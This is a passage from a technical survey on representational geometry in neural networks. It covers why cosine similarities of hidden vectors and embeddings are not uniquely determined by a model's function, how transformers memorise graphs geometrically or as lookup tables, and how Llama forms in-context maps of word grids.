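| Sum of squared readout weights | 2 | 10.5 |

In the second network, activation patching would show that these near neighbours are not interchangeable. Replacing the first hidden vector with the second changes the output from (1, 0) to (0, 1), as in the original network. The readout's large weights magnify the small difference between the two vectors. Closeness guarantees similar outputs only if later layers do not magnify small differences in this way.

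### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues derived every set of weights that minimises the training error of a two-layer linear network, and identified four classes of these solutions. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Class | What it minimises besides training error | Hidden similarities |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
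| Least-squares | Size of the whole map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden vectors plus size of W₂ | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Unique |

A task with 16 items, such as a pea, and 31 properties arranged in a hierarchy, such as being alive or being a plant, shows how much freedom the first two classes allow. Some weights solve the task while the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant. In the solution with minimum representation norm, items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar hidden vectors.

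When the inputs are linearly independent, multiplying that solution's table of hidden dot products by itself gives the table of dot products between the outputs. For example, if two outputs have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, their hidden vectors have a cosine of 1/3. The hidden geometry therefore reflects what the network has to output. With minimum weight norm, it also depends on how similar the inputs are.

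Noise in the weights favours these unique geometries. The readout magnifies any random error in W₁, and the hidden activations magnify any random error in W₂. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error therefore grows with the size of the hidden vectors plus the size of W₂. Minimising the representation norm keeps this sum small. In the example, the sum is 4 for the original network and 12.5 after applying G. The sum is at least 4 for every network that computes the same outputs, and all networks that reach 4 have a cosine of 0.

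Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because the resulting error depends only on the product W₂W₁, which G does not change. Accuracy on new data also depends only on this product, so a network can generalise perfectly and still have hidden-layer similarities unrelated to its task.

Linear networks can compute the same function with different internal similarities, which is a problem for researchers who compare networks by their hidden vectors. Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among equally good solutions and tested how well a linear regression could predict one network's hidden vectors from another's. How well it did depended more on the class of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

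### Networks with a nonlinearity

Most networks apply a nonlinear step between layers, such as ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero. An arbitrary G then generally no longer preserves the outputs, but other changes can still alter the cosines without affecting them. For example, a neuron with a readout weight of zero can be added without changing the outputs. If its activation is 10 for both inputs in the example, the hidden vectors become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.99. Ablating the neuron would show that it has no effect on the outputs, but a list of cosines would not.

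Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then changed its hidden activations for 1,024 images so that they formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. Changes that preserved the outputs exactly, such as adding unused neurons, could also obscure the task's structure in the network's internal similarities. Networks altered by rescaling or by adding or duplicating neurons generally lost accuracy faster when noise was added to their weights, as in the linear case. Before these changes, the network's internal similarities did reflect the task. Training had started from small weights, which favour such solutions, and producing the elephants required a separate optimisation.

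Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the theory to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They built networks that computed exactly the same function, a solution to XOR (yes if exactly one of two inputs is on), but had almost uncorrelated similarity tables. The tables can vary more as the number of neurons grows. If the test inputs have enough dimensions, a wide enough ReLU network can match almost any similarity table, or its opposite, without changing its function. By their formula, 4,949 neurons beyond those the function needs are enough to do this for 100 images.

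Keeping the weights as small as possible can again make the geometry unique. Unused neurons disappear, and each remaining feature counts in the similarity table according to its contribution to the output. Theiss and colleagues proved this under conditions that all six of their two-neuron XOR solutions satisfy. The proof covers exact minima in networks with one hidden layer, so it does not guarantee a unique geometry in a large model whose training only pushes weights towards smaller values.

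The linear algebra still applies to the last step of a language model, which takes the dot product of its final vector with a vector for each possible next token and converts the results to probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider two models that give identical probabilities for every input. If the vectors vary in enough directions, the final vectors of one model are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. This transformation can vary in the same way as G, so the probabilities alone do not determine the cosines.

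If the probabilities are only nearly identical, even this link can fail. When a classifier is very confident, each label's vector only has to be the best match for its own inputs, and which other labels are nearby matters little. Nielsen and colleagues used this to construct pairs of models with almost the same outputs but very different geometries. They also found large differences between some models they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that performed similarly well. Training may still favour some solutions over others, as it does in transformers that memorise a graph.

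### Cosines between factorised embeddings

Recommender systems often use a model of the same form. One matrix, A, turns a user's viewing history into a user vector, and another, B, contains a vector for each film. The dot product of the two vectors is the predicted score. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, and a user has the vector (3, 2). The scores are 5 and 1. Tripling the films' first coordinate and dividing the user's by 3 keeps the scores the same but raises the cosine between the films to 0.8. Doing this to the second coordinate instead lowers the cosine to −0.8.

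Training can rule out this rescaling through regularisation, a penalty that keeps numbers small. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, compared two common penalties. The first penalises the size of the product ABᵀ, which rescaling does not change, so the cosines remain arbitrary. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are films, one equally good solution gives every pair of different films a cosine of 0. The second penalises the sizes of the user vectors and the film vectors separately. Rescaling changes their combined size, so this penalty makes the cosines unique.

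These penalties match two of the classes in linear networks. The first penalty keeps small the same quantity as a least-squares solution, and the second keeps small the same quantity as a minimum-representation-norm solution. Steck and colleagues cite evidence that the first penalty gives better predictions on new data, so choosing a model by its accuracy may favour the one with arbitrary cosines. They also leave open whether the unique cosines produced by the second penalty are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

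Skip-gram, and therefore DeepWalk, has the same freedom, because the DeepWalk matrix determines only the products of node and context vectors. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) makes this argument for word vectors. With 300-dimensional vectors, the transformations that preserve these products but change the cosines have 45,149 degrees of freedom. NetMF divides the SVD's singular values equally between node and context vectors, and changing that split varies only one of these degrees of freedom.

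Carrington and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing cosines with people's similarity ratings for 353 pairs of words. Rescaling the coordinates of a set of word2vec vectors raised the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.80. This shows how much the score can change, but because they tuned the scaling on the same word pairs, it does not show that the new vectors are better in general. When they applied 1,000 random transformations to another set of vectors, GloVe, the scores varied widely, but the original vectors scored near the top. Training therefore probably does not arrive at one of the equivalent solutions at random.

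They also proposed a constraint that makes the cosines unique. It raised the score for GloVe from 0.60 to 0.64 but lowered the score for word2vec from 0.70 to 0.65, so making the cosines unique does not always improve them. Instead of using cosines, *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) compares embeddings by the probabilities they assign to pairs of words occurring together. The choice of G does not affect these probabilities.

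### Does training on normalised vectors help?

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, argues that the problem comes from the training rather than from cosine similarity. If training requires every film vector to have length 1, most rescalings violate that requirement. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because any arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions. Bouhsine accepts that the criticism holds for models trained on unrestricted dot products, and for deep networks in which several kinds of regularisation affect the scale of each layer.

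The reply is largely right, but its proof doesn't cover cases where stretching one coordinate offsets shrinking another. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both have length 1. Multiplying the first coordinate by 4/3 and the second by 3/4 gives (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), which also have length 1, but the cosine changes from −0.28 to 0.28. The proof also doesn't cover matrices that mix coordinates, such as G in the first example, which also keeps both hidden vectors at length 1.

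Such exceptions become harder to find with more vectors. If the first example had a third hidden vector, (0.71, 0.71), G would stretch it from length 1 to about 1.38. For vectors with k coordinates, the requirement can rule out everything except rotations and reflections once there are k(k + 1)/2 sufficiently varied vectors, which is 3 for two coordinates and 45,150 for 300. Only a large catalogue or vocabulary could meet this condition.

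Some methods avoid the problem more directly by training on the cosine between two items of the same kind, such as two versions of an image. The cosine is then the output, so it cannot change unless the function changes. Neither approach applies to the internal vectors of a language model whose training does not constrain them in either way.

### Similar information without similar geometry

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* bases its basic definition of similarity on information rather than distances or angles, so its theorem that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity need not conflict with Braun and colleagues' result. Two representations are similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does. A task computed from the input needs only information about the input, so whatever a reader can work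 out from one representation, a sufficiently powerful reader can work out from the other.

A second version of the definition limits which maps the reader can apply to the hidden vectors. If the reader may apply any affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), the vectors before and after G are perfectly similar, because G converts the first set into the second and G⁻¹ converts it back. The change in cosine from 0 to 0.9 therefore doesn't count as a difference unless the allowed maps are more restricted, for example to rotating, reflecting and uniformly rescaling the vectors.

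The two papers' results are compatible because they also mean different things by "function". Suppose two networks have identical hidden vectors, but one outputs yes where the other outputs no. For Braun and colleagues, the networks have different functions. Under the usable-information definition, their representations are functionally similar for either task, because the same readout would work on both sets of vectors.

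The experiments support the theorem within these limits. They covered 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models, none of them transformers. A pair passed the test if one layer could replace the other, after a fitted conversion, with at least 95% of the original accuracy. The chance of passing approached certainty as representational similarity approached its maximum. Many pairs with low similarity also passed, as Braun and colleagues would expect.

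The remaining disagreement is about which differences should count. A later layer can undo G, so the affine definition suits questions about what information is available to that layer. A researcher who lists nearest neighbours by cosine needs the stricter definition. Even under that definition, similarity between two whole sets of vectors does not show that two nearby vectors within one set have the same function.

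In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested 35 vision models trained on the same collection of images. Comparing the models' similarity tables, the stricter method, separated families with different architectures or training methods more clearly than predicting one model's vectors linearly from another's. Models made in the same way therefore tend to have similar geometries, even though many other geometries are mathematically possible. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the models in a family also use their vectors in the same way.

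## Transformers that memorise a graph in their weights

The theory of linear networks does not determine which of the possible geometries training will produce. Researchers can test this by training a small transformer to memorise a graph. Each node is a token with its own vector, and the model learns to respond to a node with one of its neighbours. The distances between the vectors can then be compared with the known distances in the graph. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, concluded that such models tend to arrange their vectors much as a node embedding would. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained transformers that memorised their graphs almost perfectly, but for some graphs found hardly any relation between graph distances and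 vector distances.

### Two ways to store an edge

Let f(u, v) be the score that a model gives node v as a response to node u. An associative memory keeps the edges in a lookup table W:

f(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all edges (a, b).

Here Φ(u) is the vector for node u. The vectors are arbitrary, except that any two are perpendicular or nearly so. If they are exactly perpendicular and have length 1, the dot product of Φ(u) and Φ(a) is 1 when a is u and 0 otherwise, so f is 1 for every edge and 0 for every other pair. W is then the adjacency matrix in different coordinates, and the vectors serve only to look up its entries.

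A geometric memory, in its simplest form, has no table:

f(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

The vectors now have to contain the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe them as combinations of the graph's eigenvectors, mainly the smoothest ones, so the score also reflects how many steps separate two nodes. In the street of four houses, the houses have the values 1, ½, −½ and −1, so the first house has a score of 0.5 with the second, −0.5 with the third and −1 with the fourth. A lookup table would give the third and fourth houses the same score with the first, because neither has an edge to it.

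### Finding a path from its last node

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested for geometric memory with a path-star graph, in which thousands of separate paths of equal length lead out from one root. They trained a 12-layer transformer on two kinds of example. Edge examples, which cover the whole graph, give a node as the prompt and an adjacent node as the answer. Path examples give a leaf, the last node of a path, as the prompt and the full path from the root to that leaf as the answer. The model trained on path examples for 75% of the leaves and was tested on the rest, having seen every edge of the test paths but none of those paths in full.

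The graphs had 5,000 paths of five nodes, 10,000 paths of six or 10,000 paths of ten, including the root. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on held-out leaves was as high as 100%. With 10,000 paths, chance accuracy is 0.01%. When the graph appears in the prompt instead of the training data, transformers fail at this task even on tiny graphs.

The first node after the root is the hardest to predict, because each later node is the only way to continue from the one before. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore trained some models to predict only that first node. These models also reached up to 100% accuracy on held-out leaves. So did Mamba, an architecture that processes sequences without attention. The transformer also did better than chance on a harder graph with a fork at every node, although it did worse when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths.

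On the large graphs, the model had to be trained on each edge in both directions. When trained only on outward edges, it gave paths poorly in either direction. When trained only on inward edges, it could list a path backwards from the leaf on the smaller graphs but could not give the path from the root. This resembles the reversal curse, in which a language model that has learned to recall B from A cannot recall A from B. On small graphs, a geometry formed even when training included only one direction, so reversed edges may help the model retrieve what it has stored. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not rule out that reversed edges also improve the geometry of large graphs.

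### Why a lookup table is an unlikely explanation

A model with only a lookup table would have to find the node before the leaf, then repeat this back to the start of the path. For a path of six nodes, this takes four lookups in a row within a single prediction. When training rewards only a correct first node, getting three of the four lookups right is rewarded no more than getting all four wrong. Gradient descent then gets no signal from partly correct lookups, and the search should become exponentially harder as paths get longer.

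That is an intuition, since existing hardness proofs mostly concern the worst function in a family, not this particular task. Noroozizadeh and colleagues supported it by freezing the node vectors at their starting values and training only the rest of the transformer. The model still failed after 50,000 passes through the data. This shows that training the vectors matters, although one failure does not rule out every solution that uses lookups.

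With a geometric memory, the task takes one step. If the vectors for all the nodes on a path point in roughly the same direction, the model only has to choose the neighbour of the root that best matches the leaf. In the trained models, a leaf's vector was closer to the first node of its own path than to the first nodes of other paths. The same pattern appeared in models trained only on edges, so the geometry cannot come from practice at finding paths. It was stronger in Mamba than in the transformer. After further training on first nodes, an edge-only transformer briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before its performance collapsed.

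It is unclear what leads transformers to memorise a graph as a geometry of node embeddings, because a lookup table is easier to learn. In small, wide networks with frozen vectors, gradient descent found a lookup table in two steps, while a geometry took 100 steps or more. A geometry also saves little space on a cycle or path-star graph, because a lookup table grows with the number of edges, a geometry grows with the number of nodes, and these graphs have about as many edges as nodes.

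### Smooth patterns without a bottleneck

To study the geometry alone, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the layers between input and output. This left a simple form of node2vec with one vector per node, trained on direct neighbours. Earlier explanations of why such models favour smooth eigenvectors relied on vectors with few entries, regularisation or long walks. This model had none of these. Its vectors had 100 entries, more than the graphs had nodes, but they still ended up using only a few smooth eigenvectors, a tendency known as spectral bias.

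Let V be a table with one row for each node's vector, P the real one-step probabilities and Q the model's current estimates of them. Each training step changes V by

ηCV, where C = (P − Q) + (P − Q)ᵀ

and η is the learning rate. At first, each vector matches itself much better than any other, so the model predicts that every node leads to itself and Q is close to the identity matrix. On a cycle, C then multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by −2(1 − λ), which makes the pattern shrink. With 15 nodes, the most jagged pattern shrinks about 23 times as fast as the smoothest non-constant ones.

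As the jagged patterns fade, the vectors of neighbouring nodes become more alike, and Q moves probability from each node to its neighbours. As a result, the effect of C reaches zero first on the smoothest patterns, which stop shrinking while the others continue to fade. On the cycle, two smooth patterns remain, and together they place the nodes on a circle. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this process in small graphs but have only a partial proof.

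Node2vec's maps were tidier than the transformer's, probably because this version of node2vec has no middle layer to hold a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that a transformer, by contrast, can store some edges in a table and others in its vectors.

A middle layer also allows a different arrangement. In the street, the smooth pattern alone gives the first house a score of 1 with itself and 0.5 with its neighbour, so the model would give the wrong answer. A second coordinate that alternates between 1 and −1 can fix this. The houses become (1, 1), (½, −1), (−½, 1) and (−1, −1), and the middle layer subtracts the product of the second coordinates from the product of the first. The first house now scores 0 with itself and 1.5 with its neighbour, and every other house also scores highest with its true neighbours.

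Cosine similarity is misleading for these vectors. The first house has a cosine of −0.32 with the house next door but 0.32 with the one after that. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found such zigzags in networks with middle layers or with separate input and output vectors. They still count these vectors as geometric memory, because the vectors contain the graph in a systematic form. Adding an edge from each node to itself usually removed the zigzags, since the model no longer had to lower each node's score with itself.

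### Perfect memory without matching distances

Reddy and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on graphs of 60 nodes, using vectors with 128 entries. The graphs included one-way chains and cycles, 3-regular graphs (in which each node has three links), and small-world graphs. A small-world graph is a ring in which each node is linked to its four nearest nodes, with some of the links then moved to random places. After 10,000 passes through the data, the models named a correct successor more than 99.9% of the time.

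To look for geometry, they calculated the rank correlation between graph distance and the distance between final-layer vectors. It is 1 if pairs that are further apart in the graph are always further apart in the vectors, and 0 if there is no such tendency. They then repeated the experiment with every edge running both ways:

| Graph | Original edges | All edges two-way |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.14 |
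| Cycle | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 3-regular | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.63 (already two-way) | 0.66 |

The measure has a flaw on one-way cycles. If v is k steps after u on a cycle of n nodes, then u is n − k steps after v, but their vectors have only one distance between them. If both directions were counted, the two graph distances for every pair would average n/2, so the correlation would be exactly 0 for any vectors, even if they formed a perfect circle.

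Reddy and colleagues report how much the ratio of vector distance to graph distance varies across pairs of nodes, as a standard deviation divided by a mean. Their published figures suggest that they counted each pair once, from the lower-numbered node to the higher. On the cycle, they report 1.54 for a version of the model whose vectors were almost equally far apart. Vectors exactly the same distance apart would give 1.54 if each pair counted once and 1.85 if both directions counted. With each pair counted once, a perfect circle would score about 0.75.

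So a perfect circle could not have scored 1, but it would have scored far more than 0.04. The chain avoids this problem because only one node in any pair can reach the other, so a straight line would score 1. With two-way edges, a circle would also score 1, but the cycle scored only 0.15. The low scores are therefore mostly due to the vectors.

Reddy and colleagues explain them by symmetry. If nodes are interchangeable, many arrangements solve the task equally well, and nothing in training favours one that preserves distances. But their own results are evidence against symmetry as the main cause. The two-way cycle of 60 nodes and a ring in which each node has four neighbours, with no links moved, both have 120 symmetries (60 rotations, each with or without a reflection), yet the cycle scored 0.15 and the ring 0.56.

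Shared neighbours (second-order proximity) are a better explanation. Adjacent nodes in the four-neighbour ring have two neighbours in common, so the model has to make overlapping predictions for them, which is easy if their final vectors are similar. Adjacent nodes on a cycle have no common neighbours, and no two nodes on a one-way chain have the same successor. Reddy and colleagues partly accept this explanation, since they also attribute the high scores of small-world graphs to overlapping successors.

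### The same cycle stored both ways

Several differences between the two papers cannot explain their disagreement on their own. Reddy and colleagues' scores for chains and cycles barely improved when they made the edges two-way or trained on walks of eight nodes. The scores stayed around 0.05 or below when they narrowed the vectors to 32 entries, fewer than the number of nodes, or reduced the chain's network to node vectors and a single linear layer. They also checked the input vectors, where Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for geometry, and found correlations of 0.03 for chains and 0.06 for cycles.

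The training settings are a more promising explanation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a network with one middle layer on a two-way cycle of 15 nodes, changing only how training began and proceeded. The network's vectors had 512 entries, more than enough to give all 15 nodes perpendicular labels. The table's settings include weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

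| Standard deviation of starting vectors | Learning rate | Regularisation | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | Geometric |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | Weaker geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | Lookup table |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.0001 | Weight decay of 10 | More geometric, with zigzags |
| 1 | 0.001 | Dropout of 0.4 | More geometric, with zigzags |

To check the first and third rows, they ablated the middle layer's connections between different directions of the embedding, leaving one positive or negative weight for each direction. For each node, they then subtracted the highest score of any other node from the lowest score of any true neighbour, and took the smallest of these margins. In the geometric network, it was 7.87, so the vectors could still identify every neighbour without a lookup table. In the lookup network, it was −0.75. A negative margin alone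 is weaker evidence, because other weights might have worked, but the vectors in this network were also close to perpendicular.

Reddy and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. They built their models from standard PyTorch components, and PyTorch by default initialises node vectors with a standard deviation of 1, which led to a lookup table in the smaller network. If they kept this default, their chains and cycles may have begun in conditions that favour lookup. Training on the 60-node cycle again from small vectors would test this. Reddy and colleagues say they did not explore regularisation or the choice of optimiser.

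Their measure could also have missed a zigzag. The two-coordinate vectors for the street encode it perfectly, but the rank correlation between the distances separating them and the graph distances is 0. A low score therefore shows that nearby nodes do not have nearby vectors, but it does not show that the vectors are arbitrary labels.

On the 15-node cycle, a network can name the right neighbours whether its vectors form a map of the cycle or are nearly perpendicular to one another. So even if a transformer answers perfectly, a researcher has to examine its vectors to find out whether they resemble a node embedding.

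### Replacing the vectors

A stricter test changes the vectors and leaves the rest of the network alone. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, did this with a one-layer transformer that memorised facts about many subjects, such as each person's birthplace and occupation. They proved that the vectors can be short, with a length that grows only with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. In their solution, each subject's vector combines the vectors of its attributes, and a small block after the attention layer selects the requested attribute.

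Trained models came close to this solution. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the selecting block and gave the subjects new vectors suited to an entirely new set of facts. The model recalled the new facts with the block still frozen, so the facts must have been in the vectors. However, the geometry here reflects a subject's attributes, not its distance from other subjects in a graph.

Nearby vectors are also not always interchangeable. In these experiments, no two subjects had the same answer to the same question, so replacing one subject's vector with another's would make every answer wrong, however close the two vectors were. Similarly, if node 1 on the cycle gets node 2's vector, the model names node 2's neighbours. But in the path-star task, where the model looks for a path instead of recalling an edge, swapping the vectors of two nodes on the same path could be harmless, because both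 should lead to the same first node.

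## A grid of words described in a language model's prompt

Noroozizadeh and colleagues' transformers stored a graph in their weights during training. A trained language model can also learn a graph from its prompt, without changing its weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, studied this using a task they call in-context graph tracing. They placed 16 unrelated words, including "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid and joined horizontal and vertical neighbours by edges. They took a long random walk on the grid and used the list of words it visited as the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers, had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word. The prompt didn't mention a grid, so the model could learn about it only from which words followed which.

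Park and colleagues took the model's residual stream after layer 26, averaged each word's vectors over the most recent 50 positions, and plotted the 16 averages with PCA. As the prompt grew longer, the words arranged themselves in a 4×4 grid, each one close to the words that can follow it. The grid was wider in the middle than at the edges. They attributed this to the walk visiting inner words more often.

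They also arranged the words in a ring. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as expected for two fruits, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, where the ring had placed them. But when the ring was the days of the week in a scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the normal order, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model still followed the scrambled ring well once the prompt was long enough. The usual two-dimensional plot alone would not have shown the structure that the task required.

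### Dirichlet energy

To measure how well the vectors fit the graph, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A(i, j) · ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²,

where the sum runs over all i and j, A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and h(i) is the average vector for word i. This is twice the quantity that the graph Laplacian yields, added up over all the entries of the vectors. In the street of four houses, the values 1, ½, −½ and −1 have an energy of 3. If the two middle houses swap values, the energy rises to 11.

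As the prompt grew, the energy fell, and it reached its minimum shortly before accuracy (the total probability the model gives to valid neighbours) began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues found the same order of events on a ring and a hexagonal grid, and in other Llama and Gemma models. They concluded that the model reorganises its vectors to match the graph, and that this allows it to do the task.

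A low energy alone is not enough, because 16 identical vectors would have an energy of zero. The energy never reached zero, and standardising the vectors to rule out this solution gave similar but noisier results. Park and colleagues also proved that if vectors minimise the energy while keeping some spread in several directions, their first two principal components are the two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the Laplacian. Plotting such vectors on these two components would give the same map as a spectral node embedding.

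The order of events is weaker evidence for the claim about what the reorganisation does. One process could lower the energy and, a little later, raise the accuracy without the first change causing the second.

Park and colleagues considered whether the model was merely copying. They imagined a copier that answers perfectly once the current word has appeared before. On a grid of 25 words, it should be about 87% accurate after 50 words. Llama's accuracy didn't follow the curve for this copier or for one that needs two earlier appearances. It rose slowly at first and then faster. That rules out flawless copying, but a real network might copy weakly after a word has appeared once and more strongly after it has appeared ten times.

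### Copying pairs and mixing neighbours

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that copying is enough. An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that recalls which word followed which. Suppose the walk has gone from "apple" to "bird" and later returns to "apple":

1. At "bird", a previous-token head attends to the position just before it and adds information about "apple" to the vector for "bird".
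2. At the second "apple", an induction head attends to earlier positions that carry this information, and so to "bird".
3. The induction head raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so every word recalled in this way is a valid answer. There are 48 ordered pairs of neighbours, and a walk of 1,400 words contains each of them about 29 times. A model with working induction circuits can therefore answer by copying from earlier pairs, without a map of the grid.

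The map could still appear as a side effect. A previous-token head adds something of the preceding word to each word's vector, and the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many positions, the vector for "apple" then contains "apple" plus a little of each word next to it. Arditi tested the idea by giving each of the 16 words a random vector e(i) with 4,096 entries and applying a single mixing step:

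new e(i) = e(i) + the average of e(j) over the neighbours j of i.

PCA of the original vectors showed a shapeless cloud. After the one step, it showed a clear 4×4 grid.

One step is enough because it amplifies the smoothest patterns on the grid most. Averaging over neighbours multiplies each eigenvector of the random walk by its eigenvalue λ, so adding the average to the original multiplies it by 1 + λ. On the 4×4 grid, the two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors, one varying across the grid and one varying down it, have an eigenvalue of 0.78 and grow by a factor of 1.78. The next smoothest grows by a factor of 1.5, and the one that alternates like a chessboard disappears. The first two principal components then hold about 37% of the variance, compared with about 13% if every direction had an equal share, and plotting the words on them produces a grid.

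The step also gives neighbouring words similar vectors, which is the pattern people look for in a latent space. Random vectors with this many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so any two words start with a cosine near 0. After mixing, the cosine is about 0.4 for two adjacent words in the middle of the grid, about 0.1 for two diagonal ones, and still about 0 for words three or more steps apart. A nearest-neighbour list would recover the edges of the graph, even though nobody had trained the vectors to represent it.

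Vectors from single positions in Llama show signs of this mixing. When Arditi plotted individual vectors instead of averages, those for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for "plane", and the other pairs showed a similar pattern.

### Removing the heads

Arditi then ranked all 1,024 of Llama's attention heads by how strongly they behaved like induction heads or previous-token heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Setting the outputs of the top heads to zero had these effects:

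| Heads removed | Accuracy at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads from outside both top groups | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Without the top 32 induction heads, the PCA plot still showed the grid, and accuracy kept rising with more context, though from a lower level. When the top 32 previous-token heads were removed instead, the grid lost its shape and accuracy stopped improving with more context.

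The intact grid is the most informative of these results. The model lost more than half of its accuracy even though the map remained, so the map cannot be sufficient for the task. The map might still contribute, since an accuracy of 0.40 is about twice what random guessing would achieve. Removing the previous-token heads doesn't help to decide whether it does, because in Arditi's account those heads both supply the induction circuit and produce the map, so removing them takes away both.

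Arditi also lists several limits. The mixing step adds the neighbour's vector unchanged, but a real head first multiplies it by a matrix that keeps only part of it. Mixing also happens only once, whereas a transformer has many heads and layers. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, so mixing alone does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear. The experiments cover only the 4×4 grid, where the model needs only to copy pairs.

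Arditi points to a theory by Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, to explain the late appearance. In their simplified transformer, the vectors for one word within a layer converge on a single vector as the prompt grows. The error bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the position, so it is half as large at position 400 as at position 100. At the same time, attention averages each word's vector from layer to layer over the words that can follow it, so jagged patterns fade and smooth ones remain. The theory assumes that attention has this form instead of deriving it, and Yang and colleagues report that their assumptions account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models. The theory explains how the map forms but doesn't address whether the model uses it.

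### Removing or editing the grid

Testing whether the model uses the map requires changing the map. In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed only the directions that contain the grid. He found the leading two principal components in ten runs with the same words in the same places, combined them into a three-dimensional subspace, and deleted it from Llama's vectors. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%.

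Ransome also combined this with Arditi's ablation. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and also deleting the grid subspace reduced it to 20%, just above the 18.8% he gives for chance. He concluded that the map is a significant part of how these heads contribute, though not all of it.

This is the most direct evidence that the grid is not purely a byproduct, but the control is weak. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain very little of the information that distinguishes the words, while the grid directions contain a lot. Under neighbour mixing, a word's coordinates on the map partly encode which word it is. Deleting them could therefore make it harder for an induction head to recognise "apple", even if the model doesn't use the layout. A fairer control would delete three directions that separate the words equally well but don't arrange them in a grid.

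Ransome's other results fit neighbour mixing. The grid occupied nearly the same subspace in every run that had the same words in the same places. When he shuffled the same words into different places, the subspaces hardly overlapped. If each word's vector is a mixture of its own and its neighbours' original vectors, changing the neighbours should change the subspace.

Park and colleagues had already tried a less destructive edit. They changed only the first two principal components of the vector of the last word in the prompt, to match those of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, or 68% if they changed three components. The rate was 17% without the edit and 16% with a random vector. They call the experiment preliminary and say that the components do not fully explain the predictions.

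Here the edit changes the model's behaviour in the direction expected from the map, which is stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy. But two coordinates are also enough to tell 16 words apart, so if the new coordinates make the vector look like "sand", an induction head could recall the words that followed "sand", again without using any distances.

Even if the model does use the map, nearby words are no more interchangeable than nearby nodes on the memorised cycle. Two adjacent words on a 4×4 grid have no neighbours in common, so every valid answer after one is wrong after the other. Words one diagonal step apart share two valid answers, although they are further apart on the map. A short distance on the map therefore reflects first-order proximity, meaning a direct link between two words.

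### When the model needs the map for something else

A map of the grid would help the model answer a new question about it more than a record of pairs would. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo-2-13B on 4×4 and 5×5 grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. They call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the response, and inert if it doesn't, even if someone can decode it.

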